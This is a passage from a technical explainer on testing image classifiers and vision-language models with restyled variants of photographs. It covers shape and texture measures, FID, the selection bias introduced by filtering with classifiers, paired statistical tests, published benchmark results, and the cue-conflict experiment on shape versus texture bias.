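The other two measure shape. Edge-SSIM compares maps of edge strength $S$, computed from the same kind of slopes that the Canny detector uses. SSIM (structural similarity) is a standard index that equals 1 for identical images. Gradient correlation compares the horizontal and vertical slopes directly:

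$$\text{Edge-SSIM}=\text{SSIM}\left(S(x),S(\hat x)\right)$$

$$\text{GC}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\text{corr}\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial h},\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial h}\right)+\text{corr}\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial v},\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial v}\right)\right]$$

Burgert and colleagues applied these measures to 800 ImageNet photographs. A bilateral filter averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, so it smooths fur but keeps strong outlines. Gaussian blur averages across outlines as well. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a six-by-six grid and rearranges the pieces. Its results show what values to expect when little shape is left.

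| | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge-SSIM | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Patch shuffling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

Blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter does. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it also damages shape more, but their evidence for this comes entirely from gradient correlation, since the two filters have almost the same Edge-SSIM. The measures are therefore worth reporting separately as well as averaged.

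These measures suit filters that remove detail. They apply only partly to images restyled with AdaIN, which replaces texture instead of removing it. If the variance in a patch of fur is 400 and brushstrokes raise it to 900, the ratio is 2.25, but the formula caps it at 1, the same value as for an untouched photograph. Removing the cap would distinguish these two cases, but a ratio near 1 could still mean that brushstrokes of similar contrast have replaced the fur completely.

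The shape measures have the opposite weakness, because they can be low even when the object's outline is intact. Brushstrokes add edges all over the picture, which lowers its similarity to the photograph. A cartoon outline has an edge on each side of the drawn line, where the photograph had only one edge. Gradient correlation also depends on which side of an edge is darker. If restyling turned a photograph of a dark cat on a pale wall into its exact negative, every gradient would change sign and the correlation would be −1, although Edge-SSIM would still be 1.

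For restyled images, the measures are most useful for comparing settings of one renderer. For example, if Edge-SSIM falls sharply between $\alpha=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.8$, that range is worth examining more closely in the audit. The shape measures would be more informative if computed only in a narrow band around the object's outline, but someone would have to mark the outlines first. None of the four formulas measures colour, since they work on greyscale images.

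### How much damage comes from the renderer?

Running AdaIN at $\alpha=0$ makes it possible to measure how much the decoder alone distorts the photographs, because the formula then reduces to

$$T(c,s,0)=g(f(c)).$$

The photograph passes through the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$, and the painting has no influence.

The control is to process every photograph at $\alpha=0$ with the same network, image size and file format as the variants, then test the classifier on the photographs, the reconstructions and the variants. If its accuracy is 76%, 71% and 40% respectively, 5 points of the 36-point fall appear without any restyling, and the remaining 31 are a better estimate of the effect of style. If making the variants involves enlarging small images and shrinking them again, as in the work of Siedel and colleagues, the reconstructions need the same resizing.

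This subtraction is only approximate, because Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on feature maps that AdaIN had already changed. An ordinary photograph's feature maps are not quite what it learned to decode, so its errors at $\alpha=0$ could be larger or smaller than its errors on a restyled picture. The artistic bias that An and colleagues found in the decoder may also leave faint traces of style in a reconstruction. A large fall at $\alpha=0$ is still a clear sign that the variants test the decoder as well as the classifier.

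Other renderers need their own version of this control. For CartoonGAN, a reasonable choice would be a copy of the generator saved from its first training phase, when it learns only to reproduce photographs. Canny edge detection has no decoder, so the thresholds matter more.

For images generated from text, the natural control is a picture generated without the style, but accuracy on these controls can depend on how they are generated. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified 68% of unstyled Stable Diffusion images correctly when the prompt was "A picture of a" followed by the class name, and 74% after they tuned Stable Diffusion's text input to match ImageNet's photographs.

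### How far are the variants from the photographs?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Wang and Yu used for their cartoons, puts a number on this. A trained classifier, usually Inception-v3, turns every image into a list of features. If the features of the photographs have mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and those of the variants have $\mu'$ and $C'$, then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2+\text{tr}\left(C+C'-2(CC')^{1/2}\right).$$

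The covariance describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the variants have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Two sets with the same means and covariances have a distance of 0.

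Siedel and colleagues restyled synthetic images from a diffusion model at random strengths and measured how this distance from the original training images changed.

| Share of images restyled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 3.32 | 17.67 |
| 20% | 5.97 | 4.53 | 13.94 |
| Half | 18.05 | 13.06 | 18.47 |
| All | 52.03 | 41.12 | 39.12 |

A large rise in FID is expected because AdaIN replaces the mean and standard deviation of each image's feature maps in VGG-19, and FID compares means and covariances in Inception-v3. Siedel and colleagues point out that both networks were trained on ImageNet and probably compute similar features. The rise from 2.52 to 52.03 therefore confirms that AdaIN changed the pictures a lot, but not that it damaged them. Siedel and colleagues found the restyled images useful for training. For TinyImageNet, FID fell at first, perhaps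 because a little restyling added variety that the synthetic images lacked.

FID cannot measure whether variants keep their labels, because it doesn't use labels or compare each variant with its own photograph. Randomly shuffling the labels of a set of photographs would make nearly every label wrong, but the FID between the shuffled and original sets would still be 0. A set of clear line drawings could have a very high FID even if every label were still correct. FID also depends on the network that computes the features and on the number of images, so comparisons between studies are risky. It is best used to compare batches from the same pipeline, where a sudden jump may indicate a changed setting or a colour cast.

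### Selecting variants with a classifier

If an audit finds bad variants, using a classifier to remove the remaining bad ones biases the test, because this also removes pictures that people recognise easily but the classifier does not.

Dünkel and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a CLIP-based filter with labels from people. The filter removed 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but it also removed 36% of the good ones, many of which were the harder images. As a result, ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on the filtered set than on the set that people had checked, which made the model look more robust than it was. Their improved filter discarded far fewer good images, and the falls in accuracy were then close to those on the hand-checked set.

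Selecting whole styles carries a similar risk. After their manual checks, Mussard and colleagues calculated a "fidelity" score for 25 styles. In each of 100 trials, they trained a simple classifier on features from the network EfficientNetV2, once with restyled images and once with the originals, and divided the first accuracy by the second. They kept the 20 styles with the highest average ratios, all above 0.8. This is fairer than testing a classifier trained only on photographs, because training on restyled images lets the score measure how much usable information remains. The score could still exclude a style that is easy for people but hard for EfficientNetV2.

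Selecting the original photographs with a classifier also distorts measurements of how far accuracy falls. Geirhos and colleagues used only object and texture images that all four of their networks classified correctly. This made sense for cue-conflict images, since a network's failure on a cat with elephant skin reveals little if it cannot recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat. But in a test of lost accuracy, the four networks would start at 100%, so their scores could not rise. Even a harmless change may cause errors on photographs that were classified correctly by a narrow margin, and the set no longer contains misclassified photographs that the same change might have corrected. A fifth network not used in the selection would start below 100% and seem to lose less accuracy.

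Keeping only the variants that a classifier gets wrong is a sensible way to find failures, but it gives an unfair sample with a higher share of bad images. Suppose 80 of 1,000 variants are unrecognisable and every classifier fails on them. A weak classifier that also gets 20% of the other 920 wrong has 264 failures, of which 30% are unrecognisable images. A strong classifier that gets 5% of the 920 wrong has 126 failures, of which 63% are unrecognisable. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* cites earlier research by Riccio and Tonella that found this pattern in practice. Generated images that made a system fail were more likely to be invalid when the system was good.

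The safest procedure is to draw the photographs at random, remove variants based only on people's answers, and test every classifier on the same remaining set. Reporting how many variants were removed from each class and style lets readers judge whether the removals made the test easier. If the collection is too large for people to check, an automatic filter should at least not use any model that will later be tested.

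### Labels that depend on texture or colour

Restyling removes information that some labels depend on, however well the renderer works. A pathologist may need the colour of a stained tissue sample to make a diagnosis, and AdaIN would replace that colour with the colours of a painting. In a satellite image, a field and a residential area may differ mainly in texture. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images depended heavily on colour and models for satellite images on texture, which suggests that these cues carry much of the information these tasks need.

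A classifier that fails on restyled images of this kind may not be at fault, because the images no longer contain the evidence for their labels and an expert might fail too. Auditors without medical training would miss the problem, because they could correctly say "tissue" without noticing that the sign of disease had disappeared. Variants for specialist tasks need specialist auditors, and often a milder change, such as the differences in staining between two hospitals.

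The problem can affect part of an otherwise suitable collection. Mussard and colleagues excluded images that people recognise mainly by colour, but their collection includes satellite images, diseased leaves and a set whose classes are themselves textures. In an experiment with eight classes and eight styles, accuracy on the texture set fell to about 5% for the worst combination of class and style. They attribute such low scores to small datasets, and the small aircraft set also had low scores. AdaIN may also have overwritten the textures that the labels describe.

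### Variants that are familiar to the model

Variants can pass all these checks and still not be out of distribution for a model trained on web images, because its training set may include many images in the same style, as CLIP's did. Removing copies of the test images does not solve this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined a version of CLIP's training set from which earlier researchers had removed images very similar to those in several standard test sets, and renditions still made up at least 6.4% of it.

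Li and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate how unfamiliar a test set is. They searched the web collection LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They also calculated FID from LAION using CLIP features, and got about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own set of deliberately strange distortions. The same methods would work for restyled variants. A search for "cartoon cat" would probably find many close matches, but photographs of cats with the brushwork of a random seascape may be rarer.

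Li and colleagues also treat low accuracy as a sign that a test set is unfamiliar. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy can also be low when objects are hard to recognise. They chose the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance, so low scores at that level were partly a result of that choice.

A test report that calls a set out of distribution should therefore name the training data. If the model's developer has not disclosed that data, it is safer to say that the test measures accuracy on restyled images, and to leave open whether the model had already trained on similar ones.

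## Testing models on the variants and reading the scores

In a paired test, a model classifies each photograph and its variant, and the tester records both answers. Because the subject stays the same, a change in accuracy has to come from the style, the renderer or small differences in how the model handles the two pictures.

### Running a paired test

The model has to stay frozen, meaning its weights don't change during the test and nobody uses the variants to choose its settings. A network with batch normalisation should use the means and standard deviations saved from training. If it recomputed them from the test images, its output for one cartoon would depend on the other images in the batch.

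With a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers, testers can't check the weights, but they can record the exact version and use the same prompt for every image. The number of images in each request can also affect the scores. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, sent several images at a time for efficiency and found that OpenAI's o4-mini did better with smaller groups.

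Photographs and variants also need the same resizing and cropping. Many programs cut out the central square of an image before classifying it. If the variants are already square and the photographs are not, the program may cut off a cat's head in one version and keep it in the other.

If the test uses broad classes, a rule has to turn the classifier's 1,000 probabilities into a few. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.1 for each of four kinds of cat and 0.005 for each of 100 breeds of dog. Adding the probabilities gives 0.4 for cat and 0.5 for dog, so the answer is wrongly "dog" because there are more dog classes. Li and colleagues, whose 16 broad classes cover 285 ImageNet classes, took the average instead, which in this example gives 0.1 for cat and 0.005 for dog. Averaging, though, penalises a classifier that is sure of "dog" but unsure of the breed. Either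 rule is usable if it stays the same for photographs and variants.

Results for each style and stylisation strength should stay separate, because an average can hide differences as large as the one between scores on Salvador and Oberman's cartoons and scores on their pencil drawings.

### Reading the four outcomes

Each pair has one of four outcomes. Suppose a test of 1,000 pairs gives these counts:

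| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph right | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Photograph wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 62%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Only the pairs whose outcome changed affect the gap. If $b$ is the number of pairs with only the photograph right, $c$ the number with only the variant right, and $n$ the number of pairs, the gap and its 95% interval are

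$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b=200$ and $c=20$, the interval runs from about 15.3 to 20.7 points. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 images with the same accuracies would give a wider interval, from 14.1 to 21.9. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard photograph usually has a hard variant too, and such pairs add no noise to the difference.

The table also gives the share of correct answers lost to restyling. The classifier recognised 800 photographs but failed on the variants of 200 of them, or 25%. This figure can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, because the 20 pairs with only the variant right offset some of the losses. Another classifier might have 560 pairs with both right, 240 with only the photograph right, 60 with only the variant right and 140 with both wrong. Its accuracies would also be 80% and 62%, but it would have lost 30%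 of its correct answers. Its answers are less stable, perhaps because more of them were decided by a small margin.

#### How much of the gap could be the renderer's fault?

If an audit finds that people can't recognise 8% of the variants, that is 80 pictures in a set of 1,000, and all 80 could be among the 200 losses. Unrecognisable rendering could then account for up to 8 of the 18 points, and the change in style and any subtler rendering faults would account for at least 10.

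The true share is probably a little smaller, because the classifier would have failed on some of those 80 photographs anyway. If it recognised 80% of them, like the rest, the ruined variants would account for 64 losses, or 6.4 points. Leaving out those 80 pairs gives accuracies of 80% on the photographs and 67.4% on the variants, which shrinks the gap to 12.6 points. If people have checked the whole set, it is better to calculate these figures from the actual pairs, since an audit of a sample only gives a range.

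#### Many variants of the same photograph

Restyling each of 1,000 photographs in 20 styles, as Mussard and colleagues did with their collection, gives 20,000 variants. They contain less evidence than 20,000 variants of different photographs, because a half-hidden cat is likely to cause errors in most of the styles. If the outcomes for versions of the same photograph have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth about

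$$\frac{20{,}000}{1+19\rho}$$

separate images, or roughly 3,000 for a correlation of 0.3. An easy way to get an honest interval is to draw 1,000 photographs at random with replacement, keep all the versions of each one together, and recalculate the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The size of the set also limits how small a difference between models can be detected. Li and colleagues used 273 photographs for each of their 16 classes, 4,368 in all, so that a difference of 3 points between two models would be statistically significant.

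### What ImageNet classifiers scored

In the best-known result, from a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ImageNet but only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. Five random guesses would include the right class 0.5% of the time, so the network could still recognise some of the restyled images. The same kind of network did far better after training on restyled images, which shows that the pictures still contained information about their class.

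This is a single condition at full strength, so it can't establish how accuracy would change with milder restyling.

Salvador and Oberman tested eight classifiers on milder and more uniform styles. They made ImageNet-Cartoon with the white-box cartooniser of Wang and Yu, and ImageNet-Drawing with a technique from 2012 that combines sketched lines with pencil shading. The last column of the table below is the gap divided by the accuracy on photographs.

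| Classifier | Photographs | Cartoons | Drawings | Net share lost on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% | 73% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 72% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% | 69% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% | 63% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 57.9% | 27.1% | 65% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 62.4% | 31.8% | 60% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% | 46% |
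| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 42% |

AlexNet, the oldest of these networks, lost 41 points of accuracy on the drawings, while VGG-19 lost 53. But AlexNet was also less accurate on photographs, and the two losses were almost the same as a share of each network's accuracy on photographs. The smaller drop in points therefore doesn't show that AlexNet is more robust. Reporting accuracy on both photographs and drawings lets readers calculate the loss in points or as a share.

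Accuracy on photographs is only a rough guide to accuracy on variants. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 were almost equally accurate on photographs, but DenseNet-121 was about 7 points better on both cartoons and drawings. ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, was more accurate than ViT-B/16 on photographs, equally accurate on cartoons and less accurate on drawings.

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information across all of them. Its good results on drawings may not be due to this design, because ConvNeXt-S, which uses convolutions, did almost as well, and newer networks usually differ from older ones in training as well as design.

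All eight classifiers scored 22 to 31 points higher on the cartoons than on the drawings. Drawings may be harder to classify, but the renderers could account for part of the difference.

The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested recognised 92.1% of photographs and 36.1% of the ImageNet-R renditions, which are pictures by real artists. The net share lost is 61%, between the 29% that ResNet-50 lost on generated cartoons and the 69% it lost on generated drawings. This is some evidence that the generated variants were realistically difficult, but it is weak because ImageNet-R mixes many styles and uses fewer classes.

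### Comparing models with people

A model's low score is easier to interpret if people have taken the same test. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a darkened laboratory to make this comparison. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose among 16 everyday classes. Several people saw the same images as the models, so their answers could be compared image by image.

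Only five of the study's 17 image sets are sketches, edge images, silhouettes, cue-conflict images or photographs restyled as paintings. The other 12 contain photographs damaged to varying degrees, for example by noise or blur. The finding that the best models match people on average is therefore based mostly on damaged photographs. The edge and silhouette sets have only 160 images each, so an accuracy of 80% on either has a margin of error of about 6 points.

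#### The effect of the training set

Larger training sets helped more than a better network design. Geirhos and colleagues tested otherwise standard networks trained on 14 million, 300 million and 940 million images, compared with just over a million in ImageNet. These networks did better than a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images had a higher average accuracy than the people did.

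Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, made little difference in most cases. Three versions of one such method, SimCLR, did much better than the others on noise and low contrast. But ordinary networks trained with the same altered images did just as well, so the improvement came from the alterations.

More data may help with sketches and paintings partly because a larger collection contains more of the test styles, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found for CLIP.

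#### Do models and people fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make completely different errors. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If the person's accuracy is $p_h$ and the model's is $p_m$, chance agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_hp_m+(1-p_h)(1-p_m),$$

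and error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. A value of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict.

The correction for chance matters a lot when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each right on 95% of the images still agree on 90% of them if they share no errors. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so their error consistency in that case is slightly negative, at −0.05. The comparison is more informative on harder variants. Suppose a person recognises 80% of a set of cartoons, a model recognises 62%, and they agree on 70%. Chance agreement is 57.2%, so $\kappa$ is 0.30, a moderate overlap.

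In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that people and models still made different errors, even where their accuracies were similar. Most models agreed closely with one another, whether they were trained with or without labels. Larger training sets brought models closer to people on many of the image sets, but not all.

Comparing models with people can help sort the failures. If both fail on a cartoon, the picture is the first thing to check. If people recognise it easily but ten different models do not, the models probably share a weakness, and testing another model of the same kind may add little.

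#### Newer comparisons

In 2025 Li and colleagues built a set of strangely distorted images and compared models with people on it. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, and the best models matched or beat the best people. The distortions include mosaics and overlaid stickers, so this result concerns hidden and broken-up objects more than drawing styles.

The same study found that nine models trained on the same web collection scored similarly on older, popular test sets, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with about 27 on the new distortions. A set of variants on which every model scores between 90% and 95% can't distinguish between the models well. Stronger restyling may restore the differences, as long as people can still name the objects.

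How strong should it be? Stylisation strength is no common scale, because nobody knows whether an AdaIN image at $\alpha=0.5$ is harder or easier than a line drawing with thick lines. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose measuring difficulty by how much worse people do. They used the human answers from the 2021 study and converted each accuracy $a$ into a logit, $l=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Their score for a condition is

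$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are the mean logits for distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images.

For example, if people recognise 95% of the photographs and 80% of the variants, the logits are 2.94 and 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is −3.1. A cartoon set and a sketch set with the same score are equally hard for people, so if a model does worse on the sketches, the difficulty of the pictures doesn't explain why.

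Xu, Dickens and colleagues sorted 65 conditions into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, people did no better than guessing, which makes those images nearly useless for comparing people with models. Difficulty also predicted which kinds of error people made better than the type of distortion did. Models trained on images and text together had the most consistently human-like errors, though none came close to the level of agreement between people.

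Each condition had only four participants, so the scores for individual conditions are uncertain. The method would be easy to apply to restyled images, since an audit already collects people's answers.

### Testing at three strengths

Testing several strengths of one style is simpler, because the photographs, paintings and renderer stay the same. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AdaIN at three strengths to restyle TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs in 200 classes. They wanted to find out whether descriptions of the classes can make an image classifier more robust.

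An ordinary label only tells a network that an image belongs to class 17. It contains no hint that class 17 is more like class 18 than like class 90. Gowda and colleagues supplied this information with a language model that turns a description of each class into a list of numbers. For a batch of $N$ images, let $\bar F_v$ hold the classifier's features, scaled so that each image's list has length 1, and let $\bar F_l$ hold the scaled numbers for the matching descriptions. The extra loss is

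$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\left\|\bar F_v\bar F_v^{\top}-\bar F_l\bar F_l^{\top}\right\|^2.$$

Each product is a table of similarities between all pairs of images in the batch. If the descriptions of a lion and a tiger are similar, the loss pushes the network to give lions and tigers similar features. This method, which Gowda and colleagues call explicit guidance, uses the language model only during training. A second method, implicit guidance, passes the image features through a fixed piece of a language model before classification and uses no extra loss.

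Both methods beat the ordinary network on the restyled images as the stylisation got stronger. Gowda and colleagues also tested all three networks on ImageNet-R, so their study covers both generated and collected styles.

| Training | TinyImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 58.7% | 10.6% |
| Explicit guidance | 65.6% | 15.0% |
| Implicit guidance | 60.0% | 12.1% |

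Guidance helped in both kinds of test. Part of the improvement reflects better recognition in general, since explicit guidance also raised accuracy on photographs by 7 points. But the ratio of accuracy on renditions to accuracy on photographs rose from 18% to 23%, so accuracy improved proportionally more on renditions. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the renditions have no source photographs in TinyImageNet.

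In another experiment, a network learned six styles one after another, including photographs, paintings and sketches. Accuracy was 24.2% without guidance, 24.8% with descriptions assigned to the wrong classes, 26.3% with class names alone and 27.7% with the correct descriptions. Most of the gain therefore depended on the meaning of the text rather than on simply adding a loss.

All these scores on art are low in absolute terms, and even the best network got about 85% of the renditions wrong. The networks were small and had trained on small photographs. The study is evidence about a training method and doesn't show how well large current models recognise art.

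### Models that answer questions about images

Many image models now answer questions in words, so tests can cover more than naming the main object, but the scores can also mislead in new ways. The tests below used models from 2023 to 2025 that have since been replaced. Their scores don't describe current models, but the problems of interpreting them remain.

#### BenchLMM and collected art

For *BenchLMM*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2023) took 100 images in each of five styles from the art collected in *COCO-O* and wrote questions about them. One painting shows seven elephants, but OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA-1.5 both counted five. ChatGPT compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 1.

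| Model | Photographs | Cartoon | Handmade | Painting | Sketch | Tattoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 81.5 | 63.3 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.6 | 62.0 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA-13B | 56.6 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| MiniGPT4-v2-7B | 66.4 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-4V averaged 62.6 on the five styles, 19 points below its score on photographs. As with ImageNet classifiers, the ranking on photographs did not always hold for the other styles. MiniGPT4-v2-7B scored about 10 points higher than LLaVA-13B on photographs but lower on every kind of art.

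The artworks and the photographs show different scenes and come with different questions, so the 19-point difference is not a paired gap. Some questions about the artworks, such as one that requires counting seven elephants, would be hard with a photograph too. The scores also include partial credit, so a score of 62.6 doesn't mean that 62.6% of the answers were right.

Cai and colleagues found that models did better when prompted to determine the image's style before answering. Scores therefore depend partly on the prompt, so a fair comparison uses the same prompt for photographs and art.

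#### MMDT and generated styles

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restyled photographs of everyday scenes to look like a Van Gogh, an oil painting or a watercolour. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They asked models what objects were present, how many there were, where they were and what they were like. Because each restyled picture has an original, a model's answers on the two can be compared.

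Xu, Zhang and colleagues first tested three open models on all the questions. For the final benchmark, they looked for questions that these models had answered correctly with the original photograph but incorrectly with an altered one. They kept 960, about half for restyled pictures and half for corruptions such as blur. The table gives the fall in average score, in points.

| Style | LLaVA (all questions) | InstructBLIP (all questions) | Qwen-VL (all questions) | GPT-4V (selected questions) | GPT-4o (selected questions) |
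|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 3.9 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 11.8 |
| Oil painting | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| Watercolour | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The scores don't show that GPT-4o copes worse with paintings than LLaVA does, because choosing questions a model got wrong creates a drop in accuracy even if restyling has no effect. Suppose a model guesses a lot and gets 60% of its answers right, whether or not the image is restyled. If its two answers to each question are independent, it will be right on the photograph and wrong on the restyled version in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). On a benchmark made of those questions, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 0.

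This effect is smaller for a different model but still present, because selecting failures also raises the share of damaged pictures. The selection also favours questions that models got right by guessing. GPT-4o answered only 60.5% of the selected questions correctly with the original photographs, although other models had got them right.

The selected set can still be used to rank models that played no part in the selection. The three columns for all questions are better evidence of how much restyling lowers scores in general, and they show only small falls. The order of the styles is the same in all five columns, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the Van Gogh edits were the hardest of the three.

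A small fall in a model's average score can hide a larger fall on one kind of question. Qwen-VL's score for recognising objects fell by 11 points in the Van Gogh style, from 78.5% to 67.3%, while its average over the four kinds of question fell by 6.4. For GPT-4o, each result for one style and one kind of question is based on about 40 questions, so one answer changes it by 2.5 points. GPT-4o's score for recognising objects rose from 77.5% on the original photographs to 80% in watercolour, a difference of one question.

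Label preservation is also a problem for questions about properties such as colour. In the Van Gogh style, LLaVA's score on these questions fell from 55.3% to 44.8%, while its score on questions about position rose slightly. If the edit turns a red bus orange and the question asks for its colour, "orange" describes the picture correctly but doesn't match the answer key. An audit of variants for question answering therefore has to check each answer against the restyled picture, not only whether people can still recognise the bus.

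Percentage drops also need careful reading, because they can be relative to the original score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report a relative drop of about 16% for GPT-4o over all the altered images. This is just under 10 points, from 61.5 to 51.7. For the restyled images alone, the drop is 7.7 points.

The three open models lost 2.3 to 3.5 points on generated oil paintings in MMDT, while LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 17 on real paintings in BenchLMM. Generated paintings are probably easier for models, since a painter changes more than an editing program does. But the two benchmarks also differ in models, questions and marking, and BenchLMM's gap includes any difference in difficulty between its two sets of questions.

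#### Naming objects in drawings

Ramachandran and colleagues asked general-purpose models to classify images by choosing from a list of class names. They tested the models on photographs and on collected art, including ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. For comparison, they included OpenCLIP H (a version of CLIP) and Model Soups ViT-G (a specialist classifier).

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Gap | ImageNet-R |
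|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G | 90.94% | 74.23% | 16.71 | 95.46% |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.37% | 73.24% | 11.13 | 93.76% |
| GPT-4o | 77.20% | 67.30% | 9.90 | 84.38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.78% | 69.43% | 5.35 | 82.05% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.15% | 47.11% | 2.04 | 65.05% |

Llama 3.2 has the smallest gap but also the lowest accuracy on sketches. It failed on half of the photographs, possibly because choosing from 1,000 names in a prompt is difficult, which would cause errors on photographs and sketches alike. Accuracy on sketches is a better basis than the gap for choosing a model to recognise sketches. Model Soups has the highest accuracy on sketches despite having the largest gap.

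Every model in the table did better on ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has fewer classes and fewer look-alikes among them, so the scores don't show that art is easier to recognise than photographs. A fair comparison would use each model's accuracy on photographs from the same classes.

The scores on renditions are still far above the 36% of Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50, but as with CLIP, the improvement may come as much from exposure to art from the web as from better recognition of shape. Paired variants in unusual styles could help to separate these causes, especially if the tester also varies the visual cues in each picture.

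## Finding out whether a model relies on shape or texture

Suppose ResNet-50 recognises a photograph of a cat but fails on an edge map of the same photograph. It may have relied on the fur's texture, which the edge map lacks. Or it may have relied on the outline but failed because its training set contained nothing like white lines on black. Either could cause the same fall in accuracy, so the fall doesn't show which cue the network was using.

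In a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, people and four ImageNet classifiers recognised almost all of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and did no worse on greyscale copies. The classifiers did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the difference was larger on Canny edge maps. These results could mean that the classifiers depend on texture, or that they cope badly with unfamiliar kinds of image. The next experiment therefore used images with more natural statistics, in which shape indicated one class and texture another.

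### The cue-conflict experiment

A cue-conflict image might have the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. A model that classifies it as a cat has relied on shape, and one that classifies it as an elephant has relied on texture. ResNet-50 gave one such image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues made these images with the slow method of Gatys and colleagues. The content images were the 160 object photographs, and the style images were 48 pictures of textures, three for each of 16 everyday classes. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the same object. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture class, 1,280 in total, and analysed the 1,200 whose shape and texture came from different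 classes.

Ten people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and clicked on the class they saw, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. When their answer matched either the shape class or the texture class, it was the shape class 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet) for the other three networks.

Instructions only partly changed people's answers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Geirhos and colleagues asked another group of people to ignore the shape and name the texture, the group's shape bias was still about 70%. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of the ImageNet networks, so the preference was not limited to ImageNet.

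Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks favour texture because texture is enough for the task. They cited BagNets, which can only add up evidence from small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Hardly any object has a recognisable outline in a patch that small, so a network can score fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes.

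### What the shape-bias formula leaves out

The score behind these percentages is

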